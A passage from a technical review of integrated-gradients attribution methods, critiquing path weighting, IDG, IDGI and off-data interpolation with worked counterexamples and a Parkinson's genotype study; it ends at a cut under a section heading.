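Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give a reason to doubt that gradient variation should be called "noise". They trained image networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLU units bend at zero, on three datasets and with ten seeds for each setting. Networks with sharper bends had more fine-grained gradient images on average, so much of the graininess seems to come from the function the network computes. Averaging it away produces an explanation of a smoother model, a discrepancy they call the explanation gap. They measured changes from pixel to pixel within one gradient, which is only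 indirect evidence about changes along a path.

### Shattered gradients

Kamalov and colleagues motivate their noise model with shattered gradients, a phenomenon from research on why very deep networks are hard to train. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied randomly initialised networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU units per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring values were similar, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

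The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over routes from input to output, and a route contributes to the sum only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's active routes that are also active for the other, so with L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.00000006 for 24 layers.

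Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay in gradient correlation to (3/4)^L, where L is the number of layers. Combining them with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, slows it to about 1/√L. A network with 100 layers then has a correlation of about 0.1 instead of almost zero. Skip connections are standard in current image and language models, so the exponential result for plain networks describes these models poorly.

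The theory also covers only networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and leave its effect on training as an open question. The assumption that two inputs share a quarter of the units does not hold for inputs that are very close together, because they share nearly all of them. If interpolation points are close enough, neighbouring gradients will be similar, so a short correlation length is a more plausible model than white noise. In the table above, the difference between the two models matters once there are more than about ten points.

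### The curvature argument

In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) reason from curvature, without assuming anything about randomness. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. The size of this change is at most the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue times the size of δ. Low curvature on and near the path therefore limits how much the gradients, and so the attributions, can change when the input changes. It also reduces the numerical error of the Riemann sum.

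The argument requires low curvature around the path as well as on it. In the sine example, the curvature on the path is zero, but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue reaches 1,000 in magnitude when the two pixels differ by 0.0157. The argument also requires a gradient that changes smoothly. The logit of a ReLU network has a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, and its gradient changes only in jumps, so a measured curvature of zero would not show that the gradient varies little.

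Choi and colleagues use the argument to support UNI, a method that computes a new baseline for each image. UNI first takes one training step that makes the model worse at classifying the image. It then searches near the image for an input whose output from the original model matches the worsened model's output for the image. Choi and colleagues cite plots of the model's confidence, and a table of how consistently it rises along the path, as evidence that UNI's paths have low curvature. The rank correlation between position along the path and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for ordinary IG. But the rank correlation can be 1 whether confidence climbs evenly or shoots up halfway, and the curvature is very different in those two cases. UNI's baseline is also very close to the image, which leaves less room for confidence to rise and fall.

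Their attack test is more relevant. They altered each pixel by at most 8/255, choosing the changes to disrupt the attributions while keeping the predicted class the same. The rank correlation between IG attributions before and after the attack was 0.088 for the older ResNet-18, 0.010 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.018 for the vision transformer ViT-B-16. For UNI, it was between 0.27 and 0.32 on all the models. Newer architectures evidently don't make IG stable against a deliberate attack. But the experiments used 15 interpolation points by default, so part of the instability may be numerical error.

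Smoother units may still help if training makes use of them. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised large gradients during training and found that the penalty works much better with the smooth units of modern vision transformers than with ReLU. On ImageNet, this method achieved over 90 percent of the performance of a leading method that trains on deliberately perturbed images. Their goal was stable predictions, so the effect on the stability of attributions would need a separate test.

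For language models the evidence is less direct. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied attribution patching, which uses the gradient at a single point to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's internal activity. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects. The paper cites shattered gradients as a likely cause, but a smooth, strongly curved output could produce the same failure, since in either case the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. On a much smaller model and a different task, IG with ten points did about as well as the paper's own replacement for the gradient, which suggests that averaging along a path can reduce some of the error.

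*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG performs poorly on large language models, and links this to interpolation points that are unlike the training data. Comparing gradients at different points, as Kapishnikov and colleagues did for a photograph, would at least show whether a given language model's gradients vary quickly enough for averaging to be useful.

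## Reweighting and filtering gradients on a fixed path

If the gradients are noisier on one stretch of the path than on another, a simple response is to give that stretch less weight. This changes only how the gradients are added up, not the baseline, the path or the model. Some methods give more weight to points near the input, and others to points where the output changes quickly, which in image classifiers are usually nearer the baseline.

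### Path-weighted IG

Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, multiply each gradient by a non-negative weight w(α) before integrating:

PWIGᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ w(α) · hᵢ(α) dα

As before, Δᵢ is the distance feature i moves and hᵢ(α) is its gradient at progress α along the line. A weight of 1 everywhere gives plain IG. Dummy, linearity and implementation invariance hold for any weight chosen in advance, but completeness generally fails. Adding up the attributions gives ∫w(α)g′(α) dα, where g′ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, so they miss the true change in output by

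F(x) − F(x′) − Σᵢ PWIGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (1 − w(α)) · g′(α) dα

This is zero if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes, or if the errors happen to cancel. For the earlier function F = x₁² + 3x₂, with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and weight w(α) = e^α, the attributions are 2 and 5.15, which sum to 7.15 instead of 4. Dividing the weight by its average gives 1.16 and 3, which still don't sum to 4. More interpolation points would not help, because the discrepancy is in the integral itself.

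Kamalov and colleagues used the weight e^α on brain scans from the OASIS-1 dataset, with a network that classified the stage of dementia with 99.8 percent validation accuracy. They describe the resulting maps as sharp and stable, but they show only selected maps, with no plain IG map for comparison and no measure of stability. They also clipped the attributions at the 60th and 95th percentiles, which removes visual noise regardless of the weight.

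### Path-Sampled IG

The follow-up paper by Kamalov and colleagues, from April 2026, obtains the weight from random baselines. Pick a point on the line at random, a fraction s of the way to the input, and compute plain IG from there. Feature i now moves only (1 − s)Δᵢ, and progress u along the shorter line corresponds to α = s + u(1 − s) on the original line. Changing the variable from u to α cancels the factor 1 − s:

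(1 − s)Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ hᵢ(s + u(1 − s)) du = Δᵢ · ∫ₛ¹ hᵢ(α) dα

The result is the part of the original integral that lies beyond s. A gradient at α therefore counts only if s ≤ α. The probability of this is G(α), the cumulative distribution function of s, so averaging over s gives:

PSIGᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ G(α) · hᵢ(α) dα

For example, suppose the baseline is equally likely to be at 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. The first quarter of the line counts in one run out of four, the second in two, the third in three, and the last in all four. If s is uniform between 0 and 1, the weight is α.

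This makes random sampling unnecessary, since a single weighted sum gives the average over all the baselines with the same amount of computation as ordinary IG. It also limits the method, because a cumulative distribution function never decreases, so no choice of sampling density can give gradients near the input less weight than gradients near the original baseline.

The method has its own version of completeness. Each run's attributions sum to F(x) minus the output at that run's baseline, so on average:

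Σᵢ PSIGᵢ = F(x) − E[F(x′ + s(x − x′))]

With uniform sampling, the attributions for x₁² + 3x₂ are 0.67 and 1.5. They sum to 2.17, the final output of 4 minus the average output along the line (1.83). Kamalov and colleagues point out that this average is less sensitive to local fluctuations than the output at a single baseline. But if the output rises early, the average is close to the final output, so little remains to attribute. For an output that rises steadily over the first 30 percent of the line and then stays flat, the attributions sum to only 15 percent of the change in output.

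### The variance theorem and its test

Under the white-noise model from the previous section, weighting the gradients by w(α) multiplies the attribution variance by ∫w(α)² dα. For a continuous sampling density, this integral is less than 1, so Path-Sampled IG always has lower variance than plain IG. With uniform sampling, the factor is ∫α² dα = 1/3.

Kamalov and colleagues checked this in their 1,000-trial simulation with artificial gradient noise.

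| Function | Variance, IG | Variance, Path-Sampled IG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0.00992 | 0.00333 | 0.336 |
| Quadratic: x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₃² | 0.01003 | 0.00335 | 0.334 |
| S-shaped function of the mean | 0.00982 | 0.00333 | 0.339 |

The ratios match the theorem, but the experiment's design made this almost certain. The added noise does not depend on the function, and each function's own gradients are the same in every trial, so the three rows are effectively three runs of one experiment. The paper concludes that the noise reduction holds regardless of model architecture, but it did not test a trained network.

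A lower variance is an improvement only if the noise shrinks by a larger factor than the signal. Multiplying every plain IG attribution by 0.577 would also reduce the variance to a third, without making any attribution more informative.

### Does the signal survive?

The following calculation is original and does not come from Kamalov and colleagues. Suppose the true gradient signal μ(α) for a feature is positive along the line. Plain IG has a signal of Δ∫μ dα and a noise standard deviation of σ|Δ|. With uniform sampling, the signal is Δ∫αμ dα and the standard deviation is σ|Δ|/√3. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore changes by a factor of

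√3 · c, where c = ∫αμ(α) dα / ∫μ(α) dα

Here c is the signal's centre of mass, the average position along the line weighted by the signal at each point. The ratio improves only if c is greater than 1/√3 (about 0.577).

| Function of one feature, from 0 to 1 | Centre of mass | Signal relative to IG | Noise relative to IG | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 15% higher |
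| Quadratic, x² | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 13% lower |
| Steady rise up to 0.3, then flat | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.577 | 3.8 times as high |

For the linear function, the attribution halves but its standard deviation falls only by a factor of √3, so the relative error rises. The quadratic function benefits because its gradient is largest near the input. If the lines in the simulation ran from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the S-shaped function also had its centre of mass at 0.5, and uniform sampling would have increased the relative error for two of the three functions, even though it cut the variance for all three.

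The threshold depends on the noise model. If the noise is the same at every point on the line, uniform sampling halves its standard deviation, and the threshold is 0.5. In that case, a constant gradient neither gains nor loses.

Measurements on image networks suggest that their signal usually comes too early. In experiments by Miglani and colleagues, the output of each of the three networks had on average completed 90 percent of its rise before the midpoint of the path. For Inception-v3, this took only 28 percent of the path. If the output never falls along the path, the centre of mass of its rise can be no later than 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 for Inception-v3, 0.44 for ResNet-50 and 0.54 for VGG-19, all below 0.577. These limits apply to the output as a whole, so individual pixels could still have a later centre of mass.

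The gradients near the input were also less stable. In the perturbation test by Miglani and colleagues, attributions from the later part of the path had an average maximum change of 67, 91 and 90 percent of their size for the three networks, compared with 53, 77 and 60 percent for the earlier part. For these networks, Path-Sampled IG would give the most weight to the less reliable part of the path.

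### Integrated Decision Gradients

Miglani and colleagues proposed the opposite weighting, Left IG, which uses only the part of the path before the 90 percent mark. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (IDG) replaces this abrupt cut with a gradual weight, the rate at which the output is changing:

IDGᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ hᵢ(α) · g′(α) dα

Stretches of the path where the output is flat now contribute nothing. The idea also has some statistical support. Under the white-noise model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a feature's signal-to-noise ratio is highest when the weight is proportional to that feature's signal. IDG's weighting is close to this optimum for features whose gradients rise and fall with the output's rate of change.

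The paper claims that IDG satisfies completeness and linearity under the same assumptions as IG, provided the output never decreases. A one-feature model is a counterexample to both. For F = 2x with x going from 0 to 1, the gradient and the output's rate of change are both 2, so IDG gives 4. The output changes by only 2, which violates completeness. For F = x, IDG gives 1, so doubling the model quadruples the attribution, which violates linearity. In general, the attributions sum to ∫g′(α)² dα, which need not equal the change in output.

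The paper's proof treats IDG as IG with progress measured by the output instead of by α. But changing the speed along a path leaves the exact attributions unchanged, so if the proof were right, IDG would be the same as IG. The proof leaves out the factor by which each feature's speed changes.

The sign of an attribution can also be wrong. For F = −x, the gradient and the rate of change are both −1, so their product is +1 and the feature gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the output. This matters less when a classifier's output for the predicted class rises along most of the path, but any stretch where it falls still contributes with the wrong sign.

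Evenly spaced points can easily miss most of the short stretch where the weight is large. IDG therefore first runs the model at 50 evenly spaced points, then distributes 50 gradient evaluations among the intervals in proportion to the rise in output. In one example, 31 of the 50 evaluations fell in the first fifth of the path. Bhat and Raychowdhury had rejected proportional allocation for plain IG, but it is less of a problem for IDG because gradients on flat intervals have almost no weight.

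The paper's main test compared IDG with IG, Left IG and Guided IG on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

| Network | Score | IG | Left IG | Guided IG | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Insertion | 0.498 | 0.535 | 0.547 | 0.592 |
| ResNet-101 | Deletion | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.108 |
| ResNet-152 | Insertion | 0.517 | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-152 | Deletion | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.118 |
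| ResNeXt | Insertion | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.324 |
| ResNeXt | Deletion | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.068 |

A separate comparison on ResNet-101 tested the weight and the placement of points individually and together. The weight alone improved the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135, adaptive placement alone improved it to 0.146, and the two together improved it to 0.110. Placement helps plain IG more than a reduction in numerical error alone would be expected to. Rounding may be one reason, because an interval with less than 1 percent of the total rise gets no points, so the method partly discards the flat stretch, much as Left IG does.

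Murphy and Shrestha (2026) tested IDG independently on 1,000 ImageNet photographs while evaluating their own method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*. They ranked pixels by the size of their attribution and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. IDG raised this difference from 0.080 to 0.177 on ResNet-50 and from 0.164 to 0.280 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The share of positive attribution inside the labelled object rose from 52 to 61 percent on ResNet-50 and from 47 to 54 percent on ViT-B/16.

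In their test of attribution sizes, however, IDG showed no clear advantage over IG. The test, Sensitivity-n, measures how well the sum of the attributions for a random set of pixels predicts the change in output when those pixels are removed. IDG scored 0.021 on ResNet-50 and 0.025 on ViT-B/16, while IG scored 0.020 and 0.023, differences well within the margin of error. IDG therefore seems better at finding important pixels than at measuring how much each one contributes.

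Murphy and Shrestha also found that IDG's attributions come mostly from the very start of the path. In one example, *Integrated Decision Gradients* describes the explanation from the gradients at α = 0.02 alone as excellent. An image at that point has 2 percent of its normal brightness, so IDG may reduce the influence of the flat stretch by relying more on inputs unlike the training data.

### IDGI

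In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) filter the direction of each step along the path. They split the step from one interpolation point to the next into a part that follows the gradient and a part that leaves the output unchanged. They argue that the second part explains none of the change in output, so any attribution it adds must be noise.

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) therefore replaces the usual contribution, gradient times distance moved. With d as the change in output over the step, it adds

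hᵢ² · d / Σₖ hₖ²

to the attribution for feature i. Each feature gets a share of d in proportion to its squared gradient. The shares sum to exactly d, so the attributions always sum to the total change in output, even with very few points. As a result, the completeness gap is always zero and cannot reveal whether there are enough points.

IDGI's filtering can change attributions even when there is no noise to remove. Take the linear model F = x₁ + 3x₂, whose gradients are constant, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG gives attributions of 1 and 3. IDGI divides the same total of 4 in proportion to the squared gradients, 1 and 9, which gives 0.4 and 3.6. These are the correct attributions for a different input, (0.4, 1.2), which is the point reached by following the gradient from (0, 0) until the output is 4. IDGI discards movement perpendicular to the gradient, which does not change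 the output but is needed to reach (1, 1).

IDGI also does not account for how far each feature moves. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ does not change, yet IDGI gives it an attribution of 0.3 out of a total change of 3. Because squared gradients are never negative, all attributions within a step have the same sign. For F = 3x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives 3 and −1, while IDGI gives 1.8 and 0.2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI does not satisfy linearity.

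The filter removes the spurious credit described in the previous section, where two pixels had gradients of +5 and −5 and the output stayed flat. Since d is zero there, neither pixel gets any attribution, and IDG also gives both pixels zero. But both methods also give zero for F = 5(x₁ − x₂), where the large opposite attributions were correct.

Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to IG, Guided IG and BlurIG on 11 ImageNet networks, and it improved every score for all three methods. For IG, the range of insertion scores rose from 0.203–0.388 to 0.338–0.503. Insertion scores cannot reveal errors like the one in the linear model, because IDGI still ranks the two features correctly there.

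Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiments on ten networks with 128 points. They also point out that IDGI's formula relies on a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the output as linear between one interpolation point and the place where moving along the gradient reaches the next output level. The approximation is good only when the distance between the two, |d| divided by the gradient norm, is small. IDGI should therefore need more points than the method it is applied to.

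Their results support this. On DenseNet169, increasing the number of points from 32 to 128 raised the insertion score from 0.268 to 0.388 for IG with IDGI, but only from 0.125 to 0.130 for plain IG. IG with IDGI was much better at both settings.

With BlurIG, however, IDGI slightly lowered the insertion score on three networks, for example from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2. Singhi and Kumari suggest that skip connections could be involved, but they found no mechanism. IDGI raised the BlurIG score from 0.140 to 0.377 on ResNet152V2, which also has skip connections. Plain BlurIG scored very differently on these two similar networks, so a difference in implementation is another possible explanation.

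IG with IDGI also did slightly worse than plain IG on ResNet152V2 (0.345 against 0.352) in a related test that restores pixels to a blurred image and tracks classification accuracy. With 32 points the scores had been 0.217 and 0.305, so the deficit might disappear with more points.

Singhi and Kumari also compared attributions before and after JPEG compression of the image. IDGI greatly reduced the mean squared difference for all three methods, which they interpret as better numerical stability. This could partly be an effect of scale, as with the variance of Path-Sampled IG. IDGI only divides up the actual changes in output, while IG can give large positive and negative attributions that cancel. Smaller attributions have smaller squared differences, and Singhi and Kumari don't mention rescaling the maps before comparing them. A relative measure like the one Miglani and colleagues used would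 show whether the reduction is more than an effect of scale.

Filtering the gradients does not remove the dependence on the baseline either. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) averaged IDGI over six baselines per image, including black, white and random ones. Across seven networks, the average deletion score improved from 0.070 with a single baseline to 0.053 with six. Giving more weight to baselines whose attributions did well in a removal test improved it further, to 0.050.

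## Interpolations that leave the data: measurements on a genotype model

Reweighting changes how much each interpolation point counts, but not where the points lie. Many points on a straight-line path can be unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients there may have little to do with what the model learned. Genotypes are convenient for studying this problem because one can check whether anyone in a dataset carries a given combination of genetic variants.

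### What training leaves undetermined

Fitting a model to training data constrains how its output changes between similar real examples, but not how it changes in directions in which real examples never vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank whose loan score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The bank adds taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40 percent of income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient for income rises from 0.1 to 400.1 and the gradient for taxes goes from 0 to −1,000, which makes gender look unimportant.

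Anders and colleagues also prove a general result for inputs that have D features but vary in only d independent directions across real examples. For any target explanation, some model has the same outputs as the original on all the data and gradients that match the target to within a mean squared error of d/D, after suitable scaling. If d is much smaller than D, as many researchers believe it is for photographs, the data barely constrain the gradients.

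This freedom matters even if nobody tampers with the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one might replace the word with a mask token and see how the output changes. The mask token never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random initial weights and the designer's choices.

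*WOMBAT* (2026) traces an effect of off-data inputs through a molecular model whose internal workings are known. Atoms are discrete, but integrated gradients (IG) feeds the model fractional ones. Late in the path, these cause a small spurious activation in one atom, which passes to two others and then changes the output. The resulting gradient spike makes IG fail on some molecules.

### Why an off-data point need not cause an error

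Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a single trained model's output at an unusual input is unambiguous. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, not its random seed. An off-data attribution can therefore describe the model's function correctly and still mislead the reader.

In some models, leaving the data makes no difference. Kavak and Wachinger point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every path between the same endpoints gives the same attributions. The gradient for a feature then depends only on that feature's own value, so unusual combinations have no effect, and the path matters only when features interact. On image classifiers, they also found that straightening curved paths from generative models did not consistently worsen the attributions.

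Staying on the data does not guarantee a sensible attribution either. In the loan example, suppose the baseline is an applicant with no income and no taxes, and the input is an applicant of the same gender with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4. Every point on the straight line between them is a possible applicant. Income has an attribution of 0.1 and taxes 0 under the original model, but 400.1 and −400 under the altered model. Both pairs sum to 0.1 because the data determine the total change in the model's output along the line, but not how to divide it between two features that always change together.

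*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two functions are identical on the data but IG gives one variable an attribution of 0 under the first and 0.20 under the second. The paper counts the 0.20 as an error, but the second function does depend on that variable, although not for real inputs.

To show that leaving the data is harmful in a particular model, one therefore has to show that the gradients behave differently outside the data, that this changes the attributions, and that the change makes them worse. Niwarthana and colleagues attempted to show all three in their November 2026 genotype study.

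### A route through observed people

The study uses brain scans and genotypes from 217 people, 157 of them with Parkinson's disease. Each person has 1,654 genetic variants, coded 0, 1 or 2 for the number of copies of the less common form. The model turns each code into an embedding and combines the embeddings with features from the scan. A genotype of 0.5 has no embedding, so IG has to interpolate between embeddings instead of codes, and the intermediate points correspond to no genotype.

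The path matters only if variants interact, so Niwarthana and colleagues first compared their model with one whose genotype part was additive. The probability of ranking a random patient above a random control was 0.732 for the full model and 0.681 for the additive one (p = 0.014). This suggests that the full model uses interactions, although a 10 percent test set contains only about 22 people.

Their method, cohort-path attribution, then works as follows:

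1. Connect each person in the training data to the five others with the most similar genotypes. The distance between two people is the number of variants at which they differ.
2. Choose a healthy person from the data as the baseline, and add the person whose prediction needs explaining to the graph.
3. Find the shortest route between the two, so that every stop on the way is a real person's genotype.
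4. Join the embeddings of successive people by straight segments, and integrate the gradient along each segment.
5. Repeat with other baselines and average the results.

For variant j, a single route gives

Aⱼ = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ ∇ⱼF(Φᵢ(u)) · (φⱼ(vᵢ) − φⱼ(vᵢ₋₁)) du

where vᵢ is the i-th person on the route, φⱼ(vᵢ) is the embedding of that person's variant j, and Φᵢ(u) is the point a fraction u of the way along segment i. On each segment, the attributions of all variants sum to the change in output from one person to the next. The outputs at the intermediate people cancel, so completeness holds for the whole route.

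A common shortcut changes one variant at a time and holds the rest at their final values, but its attributions need not sum to the change in output. For F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, although the output changes by only 1. On the Parkinson's model, two versions of this shortcut left relative completeness gaps of 0.29 and 0.38. With 50 points, the gap was 0.011 for IG and 0.008 for the cohort path, but the cohort path used 50 points per segment and its routes averaged 4.1 segments.

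*Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) had already used paths through real examples to explain a model of RNA splicing, taking shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph. With an all-zero baseline, the straight line identified no significant groups of features, while the neighbour path identified 488. With typical examples from a comparison class as baselines, all paths found similar numbers, so a better baseline removed most of the difference between the paths, at least by this measure, which counts significant features without checking whether they are correct.

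### Segment interiors and implementation invariance

Sarpong and Commey note that keeping inputs close to the data usually requires an additional model, whose validity also needs checking. The cohort path needs no such model. Its stops are real individuals' embeddings, but between them it still passes through embeddings that no individual has.

As a result, the method loses implementation invariance. Suppose one network embeds each genotype as its own value and outputs e₁·e₂, while another embeds the first genotype as its square root and outputs e₁²·e₂. Both networks give the same output for every possible genotype, but on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions are ½ and ½ for the first network and ⅔ and ⅓ for the second. IG has the same weakness whenever it runs on embeddings, including word embeddings.

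A person's nearest neighbour in this cohort differs from them at 198 variants on average, and the data do not determine how the change in output divides among those variants. If the two people differed at only one variant, completeness would require its attribution to equal the whole change, so the model's outputs in the interior of the path would not affect the attribution.

Even 198 is surprisingly low. The average distance to the baseline person is 612 variants, and if that is typical of unrelated people, full siblings should differ at roughly 340. The dataset contains repeat scans of the same people, which may have lowered the average of 198 and made the cohort look less sparse than it is.

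### The betweenness constraint

A route through other people can change a variant and later change it back. The variant may then get a non-zero attribution even though the baseline and the input have the same genotype there. This can't happen on a straight line, where such a variant stays constant. To prevent such attributions, Niwarthana and colleagues allow only stops at people who match both endpoints wherever the endpoints match each other. If no route satisfies this betweenness constraint, the method uses a direct edge from baseline to input, which is ordinary IG in embedding space.

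The reported distances suggest that the constraint is almost impossible to satisfy. Two endpoints that differ at 612 of 1,654 variants agree at the other 1,042, and an eligible stop must match both endpoints at all 1,042. Someone who differs from the input at 198 variants is therefore eligible only if all 198 are among the 612. If the differences fell at random, the probability of this would be 0.37¹⁹⁸, effectively zero. The differences are not random, since some variants vary much more between people than others. But even if each difference had a 90 percent chance of being among the 612, the probability would be about one in a billion, and the training set has only about 150 people.

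Under the constraint, then, nearly every route should be a direct edge. Yet the reported routes average 4.1 segments, and their attributions differ substantially from those of the straight line. The constraint was most likely not applied to these results, in which case unchanged variants can receive attributions. Niwarthana and colleagues do not report how often the method used the fallback. They announce a test without the constraint, but their results table has no separate row for it.

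### From unusual points to different attributions

Three linked measurements compare the straight line with the cohort path. The first is the integrated negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the points on a path are less probable given the genotypes in the data. Other methods use an autoencoder's reconstruction loss for the same purpose. The second is the norm and step-to-step variance of the gradients along each path. The third compares the attributions from the two paths to check whether any differences in likelihood or gradients affect the explanation.

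| Measurement | Straight line | Cohort path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated negative log-likelihood | 41.7 | 12.3 | 3.4 |
| Mean gradient norm | 2.81 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| Step-to-step variance of the gradient | 0.87 | 0.09 | 9.7 |

The low log-likelihood figure for the cohort path is almost guaranteed by construction, since the path's stops are genotypes of people in the data. The gradient norm is more informative, because the construction doesn't force gradients to be smaller near real genotypes.

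The ninefold drop in step-to-step variance is weaker evidence than it looks, because gradients at closer points tend to differ less and Niwarthana and colleagues do not state whether they matched the spacing of the points. Suppose a segment of the cohort path changes 198 variants, the straight line changes 612, and each change moves the embedding by a similar distance. The segment is then √(198/612) ≈ 0.57 times as long as the line. With the same number of points on both, the segment's points are closer together by the same factor, which cuts the mean squared change in gradient between neighboring points to about a third if the gradient changes smoothly.

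Smaller gradients also have smaller differences. If gradients shrink by a factor of 2.5 and their relative fluctuations stay the same, the variance falls by a factor of 6.3. Combined with the effect of the spacing, this would reduce the variance by a factor of about 19, twice the reported reduction. The figures therefore do not show that the gradient is less erratic relative to its size along the cohort path. However, if both paths had the same total number of points, the cohort path's points would be farther apart, and the comparison would understate its advantage.

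The cohort method and standard IG produce different attributions. Their rankings of variants have a correlation of 0.41, and their top 100 variants overlap by 38 percent. Some of this difference may come from the baselines, because the cohort method averages over several and standard IG uses one.

### Testing with genotypes that nobody has

Different attributions are not necessarily better, and the usual way to compare them is partly circular here. A deletion test resets the highest-ranked variants and measures the change in the model's output, but this produces combinations of variants that no one carries. The test therefore relies on the model's behaviour away from the data, which is what is in doubt. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues more generally that a test should not share the assumptions of the explanations it evaluates.

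Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how much damage this can do. They set an image network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours, so the correct attributions are known. One version of the network ignores colours outside its dataset, while in another those colours cause unpredictable outputs. They ranked attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the one based on the correct attributions.

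| Test | Correlation with the truth, unfamiliar colours ignored | Correlation with the truth, unfamiliar colours disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion suffers most, probably because it starts from a blank image. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that insertion gets 80 percent of its score from images far from the data, while deletion gets 80 percent of its score from images that are still fairly normal. But deletion depends more on what replaces the removed pixels. For linear models, the paper proves that IG is among the best methods if removed pixels are set to zero, whereas the plain gradient is among the best if one adds uniform noise instead.

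Niwarthana and colleagues deal with the circularity by running two protocols with opposite biases. The per-variant protocol resets each removed variant separately, which favours methods that treat variants as independent. The support-preserving protocol then replaces the altered genotype with the nearest one in the data, which favours the cohort path. They treat the per-variant result as the main one because it is biased against their own method.

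The comparison includes Expected Gradients, a version of IG that averages over real baselines, and Discretized IG, which sets each variant to a valid value but still produces combinations nobody has. It also includes KernelSHAP, which estimates each variant's contribution by swapping in genotypes from real people.

| Method | Deletion, per-variant | Deletion, support-preserving | Insertion, per-variant | Insertion, support-preserving |
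|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort path | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Discretized IG | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| IG | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Random order | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The cohort path beats IG even on the unfavourable protocol (0.39 against 0.48), a statistically significant difference, but only ties with KernelSHAP, which follows no path. On the favourable protocol, the cohort path's lead over IG grows from 0.09 to 0.12 and KernelSHAP's lead over IG grows from 0.09 to 0.11, so the choice of protocol seems to matter less than one might fear. The support-preserving protocol is also imprecise, because moving to the nearest real person changes many variants that the ranking did not select and can restore some that it did select.

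### Stability across baselines and training seeds

The cohort path's rankings are much more stable than those of IG. Across five healthy baselines, the rank of a top-100 variant had a variance of 14,800 for the cohort path and 68,400 for IG, which correspond to standard deviations of about 122 and 262 places. Across five training seeds, the average rank correlation was 0.83 for the cohort path and 0.52 for IG.

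Expected Gradients is a fairer comparison, because it also averages over baselines. It had a rank variance of 21,300 and a seed correlation of 0.68. By these measures, averaging over baselines accounts for most of the improvement across baselines and about half of the improvement across seeds.

The high agreement between seeds may also come partly from the path rather than the networks. The path depends only on the genotypes, so every retrained network is evaluated at the same points, where the same variants have changed. The model still matters, since the attributions degraded towards chance when Niwarthana and colleagues randomised its parameters.

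### Recovering planted variants

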